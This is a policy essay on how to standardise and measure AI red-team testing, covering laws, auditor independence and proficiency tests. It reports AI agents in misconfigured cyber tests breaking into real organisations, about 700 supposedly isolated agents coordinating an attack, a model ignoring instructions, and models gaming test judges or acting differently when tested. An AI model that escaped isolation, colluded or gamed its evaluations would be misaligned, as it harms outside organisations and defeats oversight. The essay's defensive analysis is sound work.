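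A certificate can also go out of date. One practitioner thought the methods for evaluating agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. An exam general enough to stay relevant after such changes may be too vague to show that a tester can do a particular job.

Rules about process can also fail to distinguish minimal work from thorough work. The interviewees gave the example of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which often requires only that a company have a procedure. A company can therefore comply with some criteria by doing very little or an enormous amount. Similarly, a rule that required only a red-team test would treat an afternoon with a list of old jailbreaks and two months' work by specialists as equal. Several interviewees feared that checks like this would lead to "compliance-washing". But detailed checks of quality are hard to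 standardise, which makes simple ones tempting.

Strict requirements can exclude capable people and firms. Newcomers may be unable to enter the field if they need practical experience before they can qualify. Separate certificates for each country would also be impractical. One auditor said the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are so demanding that the four largest consultancies have more or less taken over the market. In red teaming, strict requirements could exclude the contest entrant with 63 successful attacks, or a tester who knows how threats are worded in her own community but has no degree in computing.

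Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, and subsidies or other funding to help people and firms take part. Their interviewees suggested different levels for beginners and experienced testers. These are sensible ways to keep the profession open, but 15 interviews with people who work in or around the industry can't establish whether the profession would test AI systems better.

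### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Its code of practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply, adds evaluation by qualified, independent outsiders. A developer can skip this outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. The code also calls for valid and reproducible evaluations. This requirement comes closest to describing a sufficient test, but it does not specify how many testers or hours are needed, or how good the testers must be at finding a known flaw.

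Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Because the developer hires the auditor, Groves and colleagues would classify this as second-party work.

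Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) welcomes a move from disclosure to independent verification. The auditor, however, checks whether the developer complied with the Act and has adequate internal controls for doing so. The Act requires a developer to publish a framework that covers third-party evaluations, among other subjects. If the developer promised only a weak red-team test in that framework, an auditor could find that the developer had kept its promise.

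California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A register can help the bank avoid an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, but it can't show that a particular test was thorough.

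The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed what appears to be an earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813. Under that version, a state commission would have written minimum standards for meeting legal requirements and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond them. Buyers can't assume that the law as signed works this way.

President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it gives the bank no legal minimum for a test.

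Legislators have good reason not to require a set number of testing hours by law, because developers would aim for that number and better attack tools would soon make it meaningless. But a law could require developers to disclose how many separate campaigns the testers ran, which safeguards were on, and how many planted flaws the testers found. Buyers could then decide whether the testing was enough.

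### Tests that reached real organisations

None of this would protect an outsider from a test that goes wrong. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. The tests were misconfigured, and a contractor had run some of them. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

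OpenAI had a related failure between 11 and 13 July, when agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

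These organisations, unlike a penetration tester's clients, had not authorised anything. A testing body therefore needs a barrier that works even when the model ignores instructions, as GPT-6 Astra did a few times in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation.

The body should also test that barrier before each exercise. Someone who did not build the test environment could try to contact a harmless outside computer that the testers own. If the attempt succeeds, the exercise doesn't start. During the exercise, a person with the power to stop it should watch what the models do.

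When a contractor runs the test, the contract should name who sets up the environment, who watches it and who warns anyone affected. Otherwise the developer and the contractor may each assume that the other has isolated the model. The contract should also require the contractor to report mistakes, including those that cause no damage, because they can still invalidate the result. For example, a model that reaches the outside world may find help there that the test was meant to exclude.

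These duties change the case for certifying people first. Spotting a strange reply takes judgement, but whether a test network can reach the internet has a clear answer, and the same checks apply whoever runs the test. Process certification therefore suits this part of the work well. Accreditation could cover monitoring and accident response, which depend on the whole firm. Bodies that test dangerous capabilities probably need both process certification and accreditation before the UK has finished building its profession.

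Accidents also make it harder for outsiders to get access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company had halted external cyber evaluations.

### Independence, access and lenient testers

An independent tester with little access may reveal less than an insider with a conflict of interest. Suppose the supplier's own team finds 80 per cent of serious flaws, but the supplier leaves a quarter of them out of its report. Readers still learn of 60 per cent. If outside testers with only a chat window find 40 per cent and publish everything, readers learn of fewer. But the bank can plant flaws to estimate how many the outsiders miss, a method that would not show how many the supplier leaves out.

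Giving outsiders more access is therefore better than choosing between the two. DSIT reports that companies limit access because they fear losing trade secrets or exposing their systems to attack, and sometimes because they have no organised records to share. Its suggestions include guidelines on what each kind of test requires, and secure environments in which auditors can examine a system without taking data away. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted such environments.

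Independent testers can also choose conditions the company did not prepare for. Groves and colleagues recall that Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test and made the engine appear cleaner. The US Environmental Protection Agency exposed this in 2015. A language model may behave differently in tests even if nobody intended it to, so a developer could be sincerely wrong about its own results.

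Even a tester with full access is of little use if the supplier picked it for being lenient. Suppose an assistant has a serious flaw, each testing firm has a 70 per cent chance of finding it, and a sound assistant always passes. If the bank starts from even odds, one clean report lowers the probability of a flaw to 23 per cent. Now suppose the supplier quietly hires five firms and publishes one clean report if it gets any. The chance that at least one firm misses the flaw is

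1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

The same clean report would then lower the probability only to 45 per cent. Hiring a single firm that finds such flaws just 20 per cent of the time has almost the same effect, even if the supplier hides nothing. The firm could be honest but less thorough than its competitors, and win more work as a result.

The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories ordinarily chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Those auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the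 factories cut their pollution.

A regulator could do much the same for AI by randomly assigning testers from a register like California's and paying them from a levy on developers. Checking their work would be harder than repeating a chimney measurement, because a second red team that also finds nothing may have missed the same flaw. The regulator would have to include systems with planted flaws among some firms' ordinary jobs and remove firms that repeatedly pass those systems. It would also need enough capable firms to choose from, or random assignment could replace a skilled tester with a weak one.

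The bank can choose the testers itself, without waiting for a regulator, and have the supplier pay them a fixed fee whatever they find. It can also require the supplier to list every red-team test it has commissioned on that version of the model, including unpublished ones. Because the bank also wants to launch, its board should let someone outside the project team choose the testers.

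## How measurement standards could develop

A regulator can exclude the worst testing firms by planting flaws among their ordinary jobs, but buyers still won't know how to compare results from the rest, because the firms may not be measuring the same thing. The physicists who disagreed about sapphire didn't have this problem. They were all measuring its quality factor, Q, so everybody could see that the Moscow and Glasgow figures conflicted.

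### What a measurement needs

Before a skilled practice can become a measurement, its practitioners have to agree on what quantity to measure. For a steel bar, it might be tensile strength. For a bank's AI assistant, it could be the probability that a tester from a stated pool, working alone for 40 hours with an ordinary customer login, obtains a planted account number from the 3 March version. If the definition left out the pool, the hours or the login, two firms could get different answers without either making a mistake.

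Laboratories also need reference items with known values to check their methods. Several laboratories need to measure the same items, because a single laboratory can repeat its own mistake for years. Their stated uncertainty must cover the differences between laboratories as well as the scatter within each one.

Red teamers still need skill under these requirements, but if they measure an agreed quantity on shared test items, outsiders can find out who has that skill, even if nobody can write down what it consists of.

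### How laboratories check each other

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks that a laboratory has competent staff, suitable methods and calibrated equipment, and can evaluate the uncertainty of its results. Where possible, the laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories, often through a proficiency test.

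In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories, which measure it without knowing the accepted value. The organiser often gives each laboratory a score:

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / expected standard deviation between laboratories

Suppose the accepted strength of a batch of steel is 500 megapascals and the expected standard deviation is 8. A laboratory that reports 506 scores 0.75, which is fine, while one that reports 526 scores 3.25. By convention, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a laboratory that scores 3 or more has to find out what went wrong.

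Accreditation also covers work that is much closer to red teaming. Before the chip in a bank card gets a Common Criteria certificate, a specialised laboratory attacks it. The evaluators may fire a laser at the chip to cause errors, or measure its power use to work out a secret key. In Europe these laboratories need ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, and the certification schemes also check that the laboratories can carry out the attacks. Laboratories, chip makers and certification bodies meet in a working group that maintains a catalogue of attacks, some of it confidential. The group also agrees how to score example attacks for attack potential, a measure of the effort an attack requires, and evaluators can compare new attacks with these examples. It also spreads knowledge that each firm might otherwise keep to itself.

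Laboratories that test chips for security flaws can't calibrate an evaluator's ideas about where to aim a laser, although they can calibrate the equipment that records a chip's power use. Their certificates give the level of attack a chip should resist, but not how often the laboratory misses a flaw.

The payment-card industry tests its testers more directly. Knowles, Baron and McGarr report in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* that firms that want to scan merchants' networks for vulnerabilities must first carry out an assessment on the industry council's own systems, and must recertify every year. But scanning relies mostly on automatic tools, so it is easier to examine than a red team's search for something new.

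### A proficiency test for red teams

An organiser could build a proficiency test for AI red teams around a single chat assistant. The organiser should hold its own copy of the underlying model, so that no supplier can change or withdraw it. It would make twelve versions of the assistant, eight with a planted flaw and four without one. The flaws would range from easy to very hard to find.

Ten laboratories each provide four testers. Each tester spends 16 hours on each of three versions, using an ordinary login and without knowing how many are flawed. Together, the four testers in each laboratory cover all twelve versions. They submit saved attacks, which the organiser replays before counting them. The 120 examinations take 1,920 hours and cost $192,000 at $100 an hour, on top of the cost of building the versions.

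Each laboratory would have one chance to find each of the eight flaws. If it found six, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 35 to 97 per cent, so one round could identify only a very weak laboratory. If it kept up that rate over five rounds with new flaws each time, finding 30 out of 40, the interval would narrow to 59 to 87 per cent.

The exercise could also show how much of a result depends on who did the testing. Suppose each version should refuse the same 50 harmful requests, some versions resist better than others, and each tester's result is the percentage of requests she gets answered. A simple model divides the result into parts:

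result = average + system effect + laboratory effect + tester effect + remainder

The remainder includes luck and any tendency of a tester to do unusually well against one particular system. If the parts are independent, their variances add. Suppose the variance, in squared percentage points, is 300 for systems and 100 for each of the other three parts. The table shows how precisely different teams would then measure one assistant. The last column assumes that a different team of the same kind tests each assistant.

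| Team | Variance not due to the system | Standard deviation | Share of variation due to systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 17.3 points | 50% |
| Four testers from one laboratory | 100 + 200/4 = 150 | 12.2 points | 67% |
| 100 testers from one laboratory | 100 + 200/100 = 102 | 10.1 points | 75% |
| Four testers from four laboratories | 300/4 = 75 | 8.7 points | 80% |

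With these invented figures, four testers from different laboratories give a more precise result than 100 from the same one, who share its training, tools and favourite prompts. If a real exercise found that laboratories hardly differed, the bank could hire its whole team from one laboratory. Even if laboratories did differ, the bank could use a single one to compare two assistants, because any effect the laboratory had equally on both results would cancel out.

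Red-team tests are harder to repeat than tests of steel. A laboratory can break a steel bar only once, but it can cut several bars from the same plate. A tester who already knows about a flaw can't be tested on it again, so the organiser needs several flaws that are equally hard to find. The organiser can't know how hard a flaw is to find until many testers have tried, and by then they may have told their colleagues about it. The organiser would have to keep replacing flaws, as exam boards replace questions.

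The organiser should also include versions defended about as well as current products, and update them as products improve, because attacks that work on poorly defended systems often fail on well-defended ones.

### What went wrong in penetration testing

Penetration testers have already argued about standards. For a 2016 paper, Knowles and colleagues interviewed 54 people in 46 interviews, mostly at UK testing firms, but also at clients and at the bodies that set requirements for either side. They concluded that the industry needed standards, mainly for what happens before and after the attack.

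Clients often didn't know what they were buying. Some firms said they did not exploit the flaws they found unless asked, and interviewees complained that others sold vulnerability assessments as penetration tests. Some clients may not have wanted to know more. One tester complained that clients wanted "a tick in the box" and resented any issues found. Public bodies needed a test under the government's CHECK scheme to join a shared network. Several clients said that other clients deliberately narrowed the scope of these tests because the scheme punished them for problems.

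The reports clients received after the attack varied widely in quality. Firms scored vulnerabilities on different scales, or adjusted a common scale in their own ways, so clients struggled to compare firms or track their own progress. Only nine of the 32 interviewees from testing firms said their reports included a command or script that demonstrated each flaw. Most offered a retest instead, usually for an extra fee. An AI red-team report would have the same gap if it described a jailbreak but left out the saved messages the bank would need to replay it.

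Knowles and colleagues recommended standard terms with a minimum level of service for each type of test, and guidelines for reports and for auditors who rely on the results. They thought a common scoring system needed more discussion, since many firms saw their own as a selling point.

The study covers the attack itself in much less detail, because the researchers knew that testers were hostile to technical standards and decided in advance to concentrate on other parts of the job. Clients who can't judge how well a tester searched will also tend to complain about the report, which they can read, so the study doesn't show that the searches were good. The researchers worked in partnership with BSI, the UK's national standards body, and one of them was on its staff, so BSI had an interest in the answer. Still, the problems they describe are the ones the bank has with its supplier's report, and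 a standard could fix them without agreement on how to attack a model.

### Work under way by December 2026

Most published or planned standards for testing AI describe a process. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a planned technical specification for red teaming, will give guidance on terms, risks, attack methods, planning and carrying out tests, and reporting findings. Its published scope does not mention reference systems or a unit for measuring resistance to attack. The committee registered the project in April 2025, and the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

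ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* covers generative systems that answer text prompts with text. It will contain requirements, guidance, and methods for analysing and interpreting results, so it may come closer to measurement. A working group had written a draft by June 2026. Two other parts of the series concern process. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) applies existing software-testing standards to AI, and its *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a draft on verification and validation.

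The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Developers must test a system before they release it, and the standard recommends independent testers with relevant skills. A developer could meet the requirement with a very weak test, since the standard does not set a detection rate for the testers.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done more on measurement. Early in 2026 it released draft guidance on automated benchmark tests and a report on statistical models for analysing their results. These models separate a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its likely accuracy on similar questions. This helps to define what is being measured, but only for fixed sets of questions, which are much easier to repeat than a human attack.

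NIST's centre for evaluating advanced models, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), would be an obvious place for reference systems. But the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Laboratories in other countries would be unlikely to trust a reference value if they couldn't see how the centre arrived at it or suspected that politicians could change it.

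National AI institutes have made some progress in comparing laboratories. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the institutes' network has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and the US, with the UK as coordinator. In a first joint exercise in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model. A 2025 exercise on AI agents covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, and focused more on methodological problems than on ranking models. When institutes run the same test on the same model, any difference in their results must come from chance or from how they ran it. But these exercises used set tasks, so they can't show how much the institutes' own red teams would differ if each chose its own attacks.

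The UK's Centre for AI Measurement has the most explicit aim of turning AI testing into measurement. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains the country's measurement standards. Its *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists methods the centre will develop, including ones for defining what is being measured, quantifying uncertainty and making tests comparable. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), shows £10.5 million for the centre, excluding VAT, from April 2026 to March 2030.

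The Centre is still at an early stage. NPL planned its official launch for 10 November 2026, with a talk on moving from frameworks to protocols. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) describes a call for evidence, open until 9 October, that would help NPL decide which testing problems to tackle first. The performance indicators in DSIT's notice count research outputs (at least three a year), joint projects and events. The Centre could meet these targets without having two laboratories test the same assistant.

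In October the Treasury announced another £120 million for the UK AI Security Institute to develop standards, according to Paul in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*. The institute has experienced testers and access to unreleased models, and NPL knows how to run comparisons between laboratories. Together they could organise a proficiency test like the one sketched above for a small fraction of either budget. Other countries might join, since the UK's AI minister told ANI in December that Britain would use the G20 to seek common technical standards (*UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*).

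### Whether a standard would become a checklist

Red teams look for failures that nobody expected, but a standard could turn their work into a list of attacks that developers train against. Suppose 20 per cent of the attacks listed in a standard succeed against an assistant, as do 20 per cent of all other attacks. Its developer trains it on the list, and the success rates fall to 1 per cent for listed attacks and 15 per cent for the rest. A buyer who sees only the official result will think the risk has fallen by 95 per cent, but the success rate of unlisted attacks has fallen by only a quarter.

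The list would also go out of date. European standards take about six years on average to develop, and on 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed to speed this up. Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that the aim is to cut the time to four years, but AI developers replace their models within months. The penetration testers in Knowles and colleagues' study also opposed any new standard for individual testers, because techniques changed too fast for a document to stay current. None of the testing firms followed a single published method, and they valued the freedom to adapt a test to the client.

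These are good reasons not to standardise attacks, but they are much weaker objections to a standard that fixes the test conditions and lets testers attack as they like, as UL's ratings for safes do. The table shows how a standard for AI red teaming could do the same.

| Part of the test | What the standard would fix | What would stay free or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Kind of attacker, access, hours, version of the system | Which weaknesses to pursue, and how |
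| Scoring | Success criteria, counting rule, largest error rates allowed for the judge | The exact requests, which change each time |
| Calibration | Results on reference systems with and without planted flaws | Which flaws the organiser has planted |
| Reporting | Trials, successes, hours per tester, saved attacks, uncertainty | Findings outside the stated goals |

A rule for counting campaigns could stay useful through many generations of models, so a standard of this kind could survive a slow committee.

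Fixed conditions can still narrow the search, because testers who want a high score will concentrate on whatever earns points. The bank's tester spent a day following up an odd refusal without knowing whether it would lead to an account number, and a strict scoring system might have discouraged her. The standard could reserve perhaps a fifth of the testing hours for leads that earn no points, and require testers to report anything worrying they find.

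Developers could also train their models against the scoring. If every laboratory used the same automated judge, a model could learn to give harmful answers that the judge marks as safe. The standard should therefore set a minimum accuracy for judges and let laboratories choose and change them. If buyers or regulators punish every reported flaw, suppliers will ask for narrow tests, as public bodies reportedly did under CHECK. A minimum test scope for each type of product would make that harder.

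Attacks that testers devise freely are less repeatable than a fixed list, so their results will be more uncertain, perhaps too uncertain to rank two good assistants. A precise score on a list that the developer has trained on would still be less useful to a buyer, because it mostly reflects how well the training worked.

The checklist objection remains strong for red teaming that searches for harms nobody has yet defined. Testers can't agree on how to measure a harm they haven't thought of. A standard can require them to record what they tried and save what they found, but the number of unexpected harms they report would not measure how safe the system is.
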